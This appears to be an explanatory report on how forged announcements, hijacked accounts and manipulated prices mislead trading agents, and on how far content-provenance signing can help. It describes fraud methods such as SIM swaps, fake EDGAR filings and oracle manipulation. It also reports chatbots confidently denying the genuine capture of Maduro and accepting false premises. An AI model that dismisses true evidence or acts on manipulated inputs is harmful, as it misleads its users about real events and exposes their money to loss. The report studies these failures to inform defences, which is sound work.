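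Twitter did not yet offer two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. But the intruders reached only one of AP's channels. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, the service that supplies stories to other media. An agent that compared the tweet with the wire would have had a reason to wait, though not proof of a hoax, since an agency can publish urgent news in one place slightly before the other.

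On 9 January 2024, hackers took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted, in the name of its chair, that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. The Justice Department describes the method as a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card and then receives the victim's security codes. A court sentenced one conspirator, Eric Council Jr., to 14 months in prison. The SEC disclosed that its staff had asked X to turn off two-factor login for the account six months before the hack and had not turned it back on.

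A hacker used the SEC's X account to announce falsely that the agency had approved bitcoin exchange-traded funds. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 once the SEC had recovered the account, according to SC Media's *Hacker of SEC's X account gets 14 month jail time*. An agent would have had trouble recognizing the post as false from its content, because investors were expecting a decision that week, the SEC was responsible for announcing it, and it did approve the funds the next day. The agent would have done better to check the SEC's website, where the SEC had not published an approval order.

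### Takeover bids from firms that did not exist

Shortly before noon on 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital filed a document on EDGAR offering to buy Avon Products, the cosmetics company, for $18.75 a share. Nobody needed to hijack an account to do this. The firm's name was easy to confuse with TPG, a large investment firm. Fortune (2015) reports that Avon had been trading at around $6.50 and that PTG issued no press release, so the offer existed only on EDGAR. The shares climbed nearly 15% before the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid* puts the day's jump at 20%.

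Three weeks later, the SEC sued a Bulgarian man, Nedko Nedev, and obtained a freeze on two brokerage accounts holding about $2 million. It alleged that he and others had also used a false EDGAR filing in 2012 to raise Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory's share price, and had run a similar scheme in 2014. In March 2020 the court entered a default judgment against Nedev, so no trial tested the allegations. By then the SEC had dropped PTG Capital from the case because it was fictitious.

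An agent following Wang and Saxena's rule, which accepts an EDGAR filing as evidence, would have found the offer on the regulator's own system and bought shares. The test of standing that Louck and colleagues propose would not have helped either, since a bidder has standing to announce its own bid. The agent would have needed evidence that the bidder existed and could pay. It could also have treated the offer price, nearly three times the market price, as a reason for suspicion, or waited for a response from Avon, which soon said it had received no offer.

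The trick worked again in November 2016, when a fake offer to buy Fitbit, filed in the name of ABM Capital, briefly raised the fitness tracker maker's share price. The following year the SEC charged Robert Murray, an engineer from Virginia, with submitting the filing shortly after buying options that would gain value if the shares rose. The SEC put his profit at about $3,100. If that was enough to make the attempt worthwhile, getting a false document onto EDGAR can't have been very difficult.

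The SEC has since changed how people log in to file. Previously, anyone who held a filer's access codes could file in its name. Under EDGAR Next, which the SEC adopted in September 2024 and made compulsory for filing a year later, each person signs in with an individual account and two-factor authentication. Each filer also appoints administrators, who decide who may file for it and must confirm the list every year.

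These changes make it harder to file with somebody else's codes and easier to find out afterwards which individual made a filing. They do less to prevent a case like Avon's, because PTG obtained access as a new filer rather than by stealing a real company's codes. EDGAR already required applicants to send a notarised document when PTG applied. Whether the same fraud would fail today depends on how carefully SEC staff examine new applicants, which a better login does not change.

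### One minute and four seconds

In the case of Vinci, a French construction group, the forgers sent an email and relied on journalists to report it, without ever getting into an official channel. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, sets out the timeline in its ruling, *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024).

At 16:05 on 22 November 2016, the Paris "speed desk" of Bloomberg News, which turns press releases into instant alerts for traders, received a release that seemed to come from Vinci. It announced that an audit had uncovered accounting irregularities, that Vinci had made a loss instead of a profit, and that it had dismissed its finance chief. Bloomberg sent its first alert one minute and four seconds later. Vinci's shares fell by 18.28%. Bloomberg began deleting and correcting its alerts at 16:14, and Vinci published a denial on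 its website at 17:02. Investors who had sold after the alerts lost €6.5 million.

Bloomberg's journalists had several reasons to doubt the false Vinci release. It contained legal phrases typical of English, although Vinci was known to write to Bloomberg only in French. Its claims did not fit the healthy finances Vinci had reported a month before. The web address it gave was not the company's, and somebody had circulated another false Vinci release two years earlier. Bloomberg also had software that warned journalists about unknown sender addresses. The journalists admitted they had published without seeing the address or reading all 590 words.

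The court pointed out that checking Vinci's real website would have shown that the release wasn't there. EU law requires a listed company to publish news of this kind on its website, so its absence there is evidence against the report. The check would be weaker for a report that a chief executive had been arrested, because a company has no similar duty to announce immediately that police are questioning someone. The check also works only if the agent already knows the company's real web address, because the forgers had supplied a fake one.

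### A duty to check before publishing

The French markets regulator, the AMF, fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019. The Paris Court of Appeal cut the fine to €3 million in 2021, partly because Bloomberg had corrected the story quickly, and the Cour de cassation upheld the lower fine on 14 February 2024.

The EU's market abuse rules forbid spreading information that is likely to push a price to an artificial level if the person spreading it "knew or should have known" it was false. A separate article requires regulators to take press freedom and journalists' professional codes into account. Bloomberg argued that this article allows a penalty only for journalists who profit from a false story or mean to mislead the market, and that its staff, the victims of a sophisticated hoax, had done neither. The court held that honest journalists keep their protection as long as they follow the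 rules of their profession, and that those rules put checking the source ahead of speed.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that supported Bloomberg in the case, objects that the article exists to protect journalists and that a financial regulator should not impose editorial standards on them. It also notes that nobody ever identified the hoaxers, so Bloomberg was the only party that paid, even though it had been deceived. The penalty is hard on Bloomberg, but it gives every news desk a reason to slow down.

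The ruling is a limited precedent for agents. The court punished Bloomberg for spreading the claim, but an agent that only sells its owner's shares after reading a false report spreads nothing. An agent that forwards market news or posts about it is in a more similar position, though the ruling doesn't deal with software. The court's standard of evidence may apply to agents more readily than the penalty does. The court required a factual basis "proportionate to the nature and force" of the allegation, so a report of fraudulent accounts needs more checking than a report of a new office. Requiring an agent to have better evidence for bigger trades follows much the same principle.

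### Software that accepts only signed prices

Smart contracts already follow a strict provenance rule. They are programs that hold money and lend or pay it out automatically, and they run on some blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in agreement. A smart contract that makes loans needs the value of a borrower's collateral. It can't look up the price on a website, because the computers running it might get different answers and no longer agree. It depends on an *oracle*, a service that delivers outside data to the blockchain.

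In a common design, several providers collect prices from exchanges, and each signs its price together with the time. The program stores the public keys of the providers it accepts. When an update arrives, it checks that enough of them have signed and that the prices are recent, for instance by requiring five valid signatures on prices less than a minute old. If the update passes, the program uses the median price. If it fails, the program ignores it, and a carefully designed program also stops lending until a valid update arrives.

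An unsigned price has no effect, even if it is correct. The scheme is practical because a price is a single number in an agreed format and the developers can choose a handful of providers in advance. News does not come in such a format, and nobody can list in advance every source that might have something true to report about a company.

### A real price in a manipulated market

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, where programs accept an oracle's update only if it carries the right signature. It lost over $110 million on 11 October 2022, although nobody forged a signature. According to a complaint by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used two anonymous accounts to build large positions whose value depended on the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then rapidly bought MNGO on the three exchanges the oracle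 took its prices from.

The reported price rose more than thirteenfold in 30 minutes, which greatly increased the paper value of his positions. Mango's software let him borrow against that value, and he withdrew most of what other users had deposited. He later returned about $67 million on condition that Mango would not pursue a criminal investigation.

The oracle worked as designed and accurately reported the prices at which people were trading MNGO. Mango's mistake was to assume the collateral could be sold at the latest market price, when most of the demand came from one man who was about to stop buying.

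American courts have struggled to decide whether this was deception. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud, in what the Justice Department called its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

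DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains why the judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. The judge wrote that Eisenberg had not lied, because "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". He also had not promised to repay anything, in the judge's view, because Mango had no terms of service, only a button marked "borrow". Prosecutors appealed and argued in a December 2025 brief that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment and that Mango's user guide spelled out a borrower's obligations. They also compared Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, and people can defraud a bank that uses one.

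The claims in the CFTC's civil complaint are allegations. The acquittal depended on what Eisenberg represented, not on whether he had moved the price. The ruling is a warning to agent designers whichever side wins the appeal. If an agent lends or trades on a price that another trader has inflated, a court may decide that the agent received accurate information and used it badly.

A similar episode took place in March 2025 on Hyperliquid, another blockchain exchange. A trader's activity in a small token called JELLY left the exchange's shared fund with a position that lost value as the token's price rose, and the price then shot up. The network's operators voted to stop trading in the token and settled the position far below the market price. They saved the fund from a loss of more than $10 million by overruling the price feed, which suggests that a rule enforced by software may still need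 people who can suspend it.

### What combining feeds can fix

Suppose five providers report the price of a token as $0.99, $1.00, $1.00, $1.01 and $13.00, because the last has broken down or somebody has stolen its key. The average is $3.40, but the median is still $1.00. If at most *f* out of 2*f* + 1 reports are wrong, the median stays within the range of the correct ones. An attacker has to corrupt a majority of the providers to push it outside that range, so adding more providers helps as long as they fail independently.

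This doesn't help when the market itself has moved. If the token really is trading at $13.00, all five honest providers will report $13.00, and adding more won't change that. Mango's oracle drew on three exchanges, and Eisenberg bought on all three. *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Action Against Market Manipulation* (Johnson, 2023) describes MNGO as thinly traded, meaning few people bought or sold it, which helps explain why one trader could afford to push up the price. Raising a large company's share price thirteenfold this way would cost far more than the manipulator could hope to gain.

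A deep market gives less protection against a false belief. In 2013 the hackers pushed down the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest American companies, without having to trade, because traders who believed the tweet sold. Checking ten independent price feeds would not have revealed that the tweet was false, since prices really had fallen.

Averaging a price over time makes a brief manipulation less effective. If a token worth $1 trades at $13 for half an hour, its average price over one hour is $7, but its average over 24 hours is only $1.25. But the average responds just as slowly to real changes. If the token permanently lost half its value, the 24-hour average would still be 99 cents half an hour later, and a lender relying on it would value the collateral at almost twice what it could be sold for. Restricting how much anyone can borrow against a thinly traded token avoids that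 trade-off, since it limits the loss even when the price is wrong.

### Which failures a signature would have stopped

For each case, suppose that the genuine issuer or provider signed what it published and that whoever acted on the information refused anything unsigned.

| Case | What failed | Would a signature have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hijacked AP and SEC accounts | Control of the account | Yes, if the signing key was not available through the account |
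| The Avon and Fitbit bids | Checks on new filers | No, because an invented bidder can sign its own bid |
| The Vinci release, as Bloomberg received it | Checks on the sender | Yes |
| The Vinci alerts, as traders received them | Bloomberg's checks | No, because the alerts really came from Bloomberg |
| The Mango price | The market | No, because the reported price was genuine |

Signatures work when somebody impersonates an organisation whose key the reader could have known in advance. They fail against PTG Capital because there was no real PTG to impersonate. A certificate authority might have refused PTG a certificate, but only by investigating the firm more thoroughly than the SEC did, and then the protection would have come from the investigation rather than the signature.

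The two Vinci rows concern the same false story. Checking for a signature would have exposed it when it reached Bloomberg, but a minute later Bloomberg had published it in an authentic alert, just as Reuters did with the false tariff headline of April 2025. An agent that accepts signed news from a reputable agency depends on that agency to have checked its own source's signature. To verify the story independently, the agent would have to trace it back to Vinci and check it there.

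These examples don't establish a failure rate. EDGAR receives thousands of documents on an ordinary working day, and only a handful of false takeover bids are known from more than a decade, so a filing there is still far better evidence than a stranger's post. But an agent that treats official sources as beyond doubt would place its largest trades on the few false filings that get through. On 14 May 2015, such an agent would have bought Avon stock without limit, at a price that collapsed as soon as somebody asked who PTG Capital was.

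## How much of what agents read carries provenance?

An agent can validate a manifest only if someone signed the file and nothing removed the manifest before the file reached the agent. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey of news publishers' online photographs, analysed 7,350 images on 1 November 2026 and found C2PA manifests in only about 40 (0.54%).

Metawatch reached 477 of the 554 publishers on its list that day, in 122 countries. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the software checks only the lead images of up to 20 recent articles from each site. Lead images are the ones most likely to come from a news agency with their metadata intact, so the sample should overstate how often publishers' images carry provenance. But Metawatch looks only for embedded manifests and would miss one that a watermark could recover. Some sites also show automated visitors different pages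 than they show people, but that matters less here because agents are automated visitors too.

The July survey found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three, the design service Canva two and IPTC itself four, evidently the four on its own website. No camera maker or news publisher is among the listed signers, although a file that Adobe's software signed could also contain an earlier manifest from a camera. Two of the 15 failed validation, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the file had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery service recompresses an image.

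The rate more than doubled between July and November, but the numbers are small. Each site can contribute up to 20 images, so two publishers that began signing could account for the whole increase.

### Pictures that people find suspicious

A Japanese count gives a much higher figure. GameBusiness.jp's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割* (2026) reports that a free website that estimates whether an image is AI-generated found C2PA data in 5.8% of the 31,734 checks it ran between 16 September and 1 November 2026. Uravation, a Tokyo company that sells training and consulting on generative AI, runs the site.

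| Sample | Size | Share with C2PA data |
|---|---|---|
| Lead images on news sites, July 2026 | 6,845 | 0.22% |
| Lead images on news sites, November 2026 | 7,350 | 0.54% |
| Images submitted to Uravation, September to November 2026 | 31,734 | 5.8% |

The samples differ in ways that probably explain the gap. People tend to submit a picture to such a site when they suspect AI made it, and the big AI image generators sign their output. People can also submit the original file, whereas Metawatch checks what is left after a publisher has processed it. The file formats fit this explanation. Uravation found C2PA data in 14.6% of PNG files, a format many AI tools output, but in only 0.3% of WebP files, a format websites often convert images to for faster loading.

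Uravation also found that provenance data can identify AI-generated images that analysis of their appearance misses. In 2,139 checks, the file recorded that AI had generated the image, but the software rated only 39.9% of those images as likely to be AI-generated when it judged them by appearance alone.

Both counts cover only images, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for how many company announcements, regulatory filings or news stories carry a signature. The portfolio agent could use the counts to estimate its chance of finding credentials on the photograph from the police station, but not on the post about the arrest.

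In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That number seems to count members of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group Adobe founded to promote the technology. The group's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gives its membership as more than 6,000, while IPTC puts C2PA's own membership at a little over 400. Neither number measures how much material the members sign.

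### Cameras and phones

Leica sold the first consumer camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Canon and Sony have since added Content Credentials to professional models, and Canon designed its system for news organisations. As of December 2026, Sony's signing service for photographers, *Camera Authenticity Solution*, covered still images but not video, although Sony also sells a professional video camera that signs its footage.

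Phones matter more for volume. The Content Authenticity Initiative credits Google's Pixel 10 with putting provenance "into the hands of millions of people". Samsung's Galaxy S25, however, added credentials to a picture only if the owner had edited it with AI. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* called this backward in 2025, because ordinary photographs, which somebody might need to prove authentic, got no credentials.

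PetaPixel also asked the camera makers why they were moving so slowly. Many were waiting for news organisations to adopt the system, while news organisations were waiting for more cameras to support it. Agent developers have a reason to wait too, because they gain little from building a check that almost no file can pass. Until they build one, publishers gain little from signing files for agents to check.

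### Apple's separate system

Apple introduced its own provenance system, Reference Image, in September 2026 as an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA attaches provenance after the camera captures the picture, so an attacker who compromises the device or a later editing step can alter the picture without viewers knowing. It also warns that tying a picture to a particular device or person could endanger photographers.

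In Apple's system, the image sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives it. Apple's cloud service then turns the data into a viewable picture, which Apple says even its own staff cannot see. If someone creates a fraudulent image, Apple can revoke it without revealing who took it.

The system's dates are also more reliable than those in the C2PA files that Golaszewski and colleagues redated. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and requests another after taking the picture. Both timestamps go into the signed record, so the picture must have been taken between them. An agent could then rule out that a picture of the chief executive visiting the police was taken three years ago.

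Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes the feature but says it leaves some questions unanswered. Gregory and colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS have argued for something like it for more than a decade. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised a more basic objection, that someone could photograph a fake displayed on a screen and the sensor would correctly sign the result as a real photo. Sony says its cameras can tell a three-dimensional subject from an image on a screen, a capability aimed at the same trick.

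For now, Apple's feature will add few signed pictures to what agents read, because it works only on the main camera of two expensive phones and the photographer has to turn it on. If Apple keeps its system separate from C2PA, developers will have to support both systems.

### News publishers and governments

Some broadcasters routinely sign their journalism. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a single video file. IPTC reports that at a conference in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its work, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had been using C2PA in production for a year.

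News agencies could have a wider effect because they supply many other outlets. Agence France-Presse is working with the software company Dalet to build C2PA into the way it encodes and distributes news video (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*). They expect to finish a proof of concept in the first quarter of 2027.

A publisher's identity statement would tell an agent which news organisation stands behind a picture. IPTC estimates that the certificate for this statement costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, and says most of the cost of adopting the signing system comes from fitting it into the newsroom's existing software. It lists seven commercial products that can sign media, but knows of only one with built-in support for the kind of identity statement it recommends.

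The British government has started something closer to signed announcements. On 6 October 2026, Government Communications, the civil service's communications body, said it would test Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks, so that people could check that it came from government. It recommends checking with Adobe's Inspect, the same tool that accepted the Nikon camera's signature on an AI image.

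### What survives publication

Publishers' own systems can remove a manifest, just as uploads and screenshots can. Content management software often copies an image in several sizes, and each copy needs its own signature. The delivery networks that speed up websites may also discard attached data to save space.

Metawatch also looks for older kinds of metadata, such as the photographer's name, the caption and the copyright notice, which news agencies have long trained their staff to fill in. Yet only 9.9% of the images sampled in November had any of the fields IPTC looks for, and 377 of the 477 publishers had none on any of their images in the sample. IPTC can't tell in each case whether a publisher removed the data or never added it, but says that much of it disappears before readers see the picture. Signed manifests have to pass through the same systems on their way to readers.

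Publishers can fix this. A 2019 survey by another company, IMATAG, found credits on none of *USA Today*'s images, and Metawatch now finds them on 95% of the newspaper's lead images. IPTC says most delivery networks can be set to keep metadata, or even to keep C2PA data specifically. But between June and September 2026, 18 publishers lost all their conventional metadata, while only nine that had none gained some.

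Social networks mostly use credentials to decide what label to show. TikTok reads them when someone uploads a file and marks the post if they record the use of AI. YouTube uses them to label video captured with a camera. LinkedIn shows a badge but removes the credentials from the displayed copy. An agent that reads such a site gets, at best, the platform's account of what the manifest contained.

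TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. It has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), but it used a combination of Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, labelling tools and guidance to creators, so the total doesn't show how many files had a manifest. X, where the false tariff headline and the fake bitcoin approval both appeared, joined C2PA as Twitter in 2021, but it isn't on the list of steering committee members that IPTC published in July 2026.

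### Text and the evidence that stands in for a signature

An agent that trades or pays bills reads mostly text and numbers. Prices can come with a signature, as they do in blockchain oracle systems. C2PA's standard allows text to be signed, but the widely used products that implement it are cameras, image generators and photo editors.

Most people and most agents learn of an announcement from somebody else's rewriting of it. Journalists quote one sentence of a press release, translate it, shorten it or add context. The release's signature can't cover any of these versions, and a news agency's signature on its own article wouldn't verify the release behind it.

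IPTC's members began to address this on 21 October 2026, when they voted to set up a working group on machine-readable news built from the smallest units of journalism instead of whole articles. The group has only just begun its work. At the same meeting, members discussed whether a newsroom could trace a quotation to its source with cryptographic proof. On 7 April 2025, a check of that kind would have traced the tariff headline to Kevin Hassett's interview or shown that there was no link between them.

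In the meantime, an agent can rely on older technologies built for other purposes. When it connects to a company's website over HTTPS, the site's certificate shows that the agent has reached a server for that domain, and encryption prevents anyone from changing the page on the way. The agent still has to know the company's real domain, since a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain with one letter changed.

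The evidence also lasts only as long as the connection. HTTPS protects the page in transit but doesn't sign its text. If a data vendor copies the announcement into a news feed, an agent that reads the feed can verify only that it is connected to the vendor. To check the announcement, the agent has to visit the company's site.

Email has something closer to a real signature. Under the DKIM standard, the sender's mail system signs the message, and the recipient's system checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's key signed the message, but not which employee wrote it or whether an intruder was using the account. Checking the signature alone would not have exposed the false Vinci release, since forgers can sign mail from any domain they register. The recipient would also have needed a list of the domains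 Vinci really uses for email.

An agent can use a filing number to find the exact document, but the number alone proves nothing. All these methods can tie a statement to a domain or a filing system, but only if the agent goes back to the source. None provides proof that stays with the text when it is copied, which Content Credentials were meant to add.

### Laws about AI output

New transparency laws are likely to increase the amount of marked content, but most of the marks will identify content as AI-generated. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which is due to apply from August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

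The EU AI Act doesn't require publishers to sign genuine work. In *Drupal and C2PA*, Pagano (2026), a web developer who builds signing tools, describes the visible label as a publisher's obligation and the signature as extra evidence. 久遠 reports that an executive at Agence France-Presse wants to go further than Article 50 of the Act by watermarking all content, whether or not AI was involved.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, but it doesn't cover text. An amendment passed in 2025 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 and added others. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let owners include provenance data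 in what they capture.

California's later duties would help an agent more than the AI labels would. If platforms stop removing manifests and more phones can create them, an agent will have more to check. But the amendment lets camera owners choose whether to create manifests, and it doesn't require companies to sign their press releases.

An AI label is also poor evidence about whether an announcement is genuine. An agent that treated labelled text as false and unlabelled text as true could reject a true statement about profits that a company drafted with AI, and accept a false one that a fraudster typed by hand.

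### Checking tools on sale

Companies have begun to sell provenance checks for agents. Digimarc, a watermarking company, offers software that lets an agent sign files, verify them and keep a record of what it used, according to Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*. Agents use it through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Digimarc says the software issues a signature only if the agent's identity, the state of the file and the time of the request all meet the customer's rules. It can also add a watermark in case the file loses its manifest, the signed record of its provenance.

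These are the vendor's claims, and the announcement gives no test results. Digimarc launched the product with a small group of partners. The design makes most sense inside one organisation, or among a few that cooperate, where the customer can make sure every agent signs its work. A purchasing agent could refuse an invoice that the company's own accounts agent had not signed. The software can't supply missing signatures for content from outside, such as a stranger's post about an arrest.

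OpenAI offers a free checking website and a version that developers can build into their own products. The checker looks for C2PA data and watermarks in images and audio, but only to identify files generated by OpenAI's tools. If it finds nothing, the file could be a real photograph, the output of another company's model, or an OpenAI image that has lost its C2PA data and watermarks.

In 2025 Digimarc released a Chrome extension that displayed the provenance credentials of images on any web page. PetaPixel tried it for two weeks and found it mostly useless, because almost no photographs online had credentials.

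## What does it cost to reject genuine information?

An agent that refused every photograph without credentials would today refuse nearly every genuine photograph on the web. How much its owner loses depends on how many forgeries are mixed in with the genuine photographs, and on how much the owner gains when the agent acts on a genuine one.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agent receives 1,000 announcements, 10 of which are forgeries, and no forger can produce a valid signature. Acting on a genuine announcement gains the owner 1 unit, and acting on a forgery loses the owner 50. Doing nothing has no effect.

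Let *p* be the probability that an unsigned announcement is a forgery. On average, acting on it pays if

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 50,

so *p* has to be below 1/51, or about 1.96%.

Suppose issuers sign 5% of their genuine announcements. On average, 940.5 of the 990 genuine announcements then arrive unsigned, along with the 10 forgeries, so *p* is 10/950.5, or about 1.05%. That is below the break-even point, so the agent should act. If issuers sign 95%, an average of 49.5 genuine announcements arrive unsigned, *p* rises to 10/59.5, or about 16.8%, and the agent should wait.

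| Forgeries per 1,000 | Genuine items with a signature | Chance that an unsigned item is a forgery | Result of acting on every unsigned item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.05% | +440.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 16.8% | −450.5 |
| 30 | 5% | 3.2% | −578.5 |

When very few issuers sign their announcements, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery, raising the probability only from 1% to 1.05%. With 10 forgeries, the right decision changes once issuers sign just under half of their genuine announcements.

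The last row shows how fragile the first result is. With 30 forgeries instead of 10, waiting is again the better choice, even though issuers still sign only 5%. Even 19 forgeries would be enough. An agent's developer would need to know whether forgeries make up 1% or 2% of what the agent reads, and nobody seems to have measured that.

The share of forgeries also wouldn't stay fixed. If agents acted freely on unsigned announcements, forgery would become more profitable and more common. If agents insisted on signatures, some forgers would try to steal signing keys or take over official accounts instead, and the assumption that no forgery has a signature would fail.

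Stakes vary even more. In the earlier example of the $3,000 holding, selling everything saved the owner $600 if the arrest report was true and cost $150 if it was false, so the agent should sell unless the report is more than 80% likely to be false. A transfer to a stranger might save a small late fee if the request is genuine and lose the whole sum if it is fake. One threshold for all consequential actions would be far too strict for some and too lax for others.

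### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Even an agent with no rule about signatures can reject true news because it conflicts with what its model learned in training. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that WIRED asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, and also asked the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that any such reports probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

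WIRED's explanation was that a model knows nothing about events after its training data ends, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got the right answer, supported by search results. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The more likely cause is the automatic routing that decides whether a question needs a web search. Chatbots don't search every time because searching is slow and expensive.

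Perplexity's spokesperson gave WIRED a different reason, saying the system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. A check meant to catch abuse had therefore contributed to a false rejection.

Fakes were circulating at the same time. *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) traced a picture of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro back to an X user who said he had made it with AI. An agent that checked the picture's provenance might have correctly judged it synthetic, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the capture was a hoax, because authentic photographs also showed Maduro in custody.

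### Whether later models still do it

Training data always ends some time before people use a model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a comparison from June, lists January 2026 as the latest cutoff for any Anthropic model then available. Training data with that cutoff might cover the news about Maduro but not anything that happened in the spring.

In April, ChatGPT was still denying that Maduro had been captured. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a conversation in which the blogger listed CNN, ABC News, Al Jazeera and NPR among the outlets that had reported the capture. ChatGPT answered that the list might come from faulty search results or spoofed pages. It had reason to doubt the list, since anybody can type the names of reputable outlets, but it could have searched for the articles. Instead, it insisted that Maduro was still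 in power. One user's conversation can't show how often this happened.

Before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could not convince the model that the year was 2025, even by showing it news articles, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date once it had access to current information from the web. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported that the model's written reasoning still treated genuine search results as satire, fiction or part of a test, though its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

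That matches the best large measurement, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots over two weeks in February with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% right, whatever it wrote about the year in its reasoning. Three others also passed 90%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. Without web search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%, still above the 20% expected from chance. Over 70% of errors came from failing to find the right source.

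These conditions are favourable because the BBC is easy to find and the options narrow down the answer. When the researchers removed the options on one day in April, accuracy fell by an average of 16% to 17%.

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, a July test, is less rigorous but covers more products. It put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English, 44 of them about facts that had recently changed, such as prices, laws and officeholders. The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers. The article reports an error rate of 16%, but its total includes the control questions. The rate on the changed facts alone was about 18%. No assistant invented a change in 195 answers to questions where nothing had changed.

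Each product gave 100 answers. The number that were outdated or wrong was 0 for Claude, 8 for ChatGPT, 16 for Gemini and 52 for Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot visibly searched the web, so searching doesn't guarantee that an answer is current or correct. The author, who writes for marketers, says the counts show a general pattern rather than precise error rates.

By mid-2026, some widely used assistants still confidently gave out-of-date facts, and at least one rarely did. The tests predate the newest models, and most measured how chatbots answer questions. A trading agent usually already has the news, so it doesn't have to find it, but it can still disbelieve what it reads.

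### Teaching a model to doubt

Warning an agent about manipulation can backfire, even though it is an obvious defence against planted false information. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) show how in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They analysed 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined and wrote a guide to the persuasion strategies in them, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority. They then gave models the guide and asked them to rate how believable new claims were on a scale from 1 to 7.

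True reports, like false ones, can cite authorities and frighten people. For claims on which Gemini 2.5 Flash reported having no factual basis, the guide lowered the model's average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its ratings of false claims, so the model became worse at telling the two apart.

Guo and colleagues then added a short reminder that a persuasive style does not prove a claim false. Gemini's ratings of true and false claims had differed by 0.88 points without a guide and by 0.44 with the guide alone. With the reminder added, the gap widened to 1.96. GPT-4o-mini improved with the guide alone and again with the reminder. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims and none of the true ones, so part of the gain may reflect a difference in writing style. Still, a small change in wording determined whether the guide made Gemini better or worse, and a developer who tested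 only on false claims would have missed the harm.

Genuine reports of unusual events are especially likely to be wrongly rejected. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found that a model judging videos by their content was too sceptical of strange but genuine events, and that it may penalise rare events that lack the usual footage. A model that rejects whatever seems implausible will do well on ordinary days but fail when the news matters most to an investor.

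Scepticism about the news doesn't even protect a model from falsehoods in general. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false premise to their questions, chatbots' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

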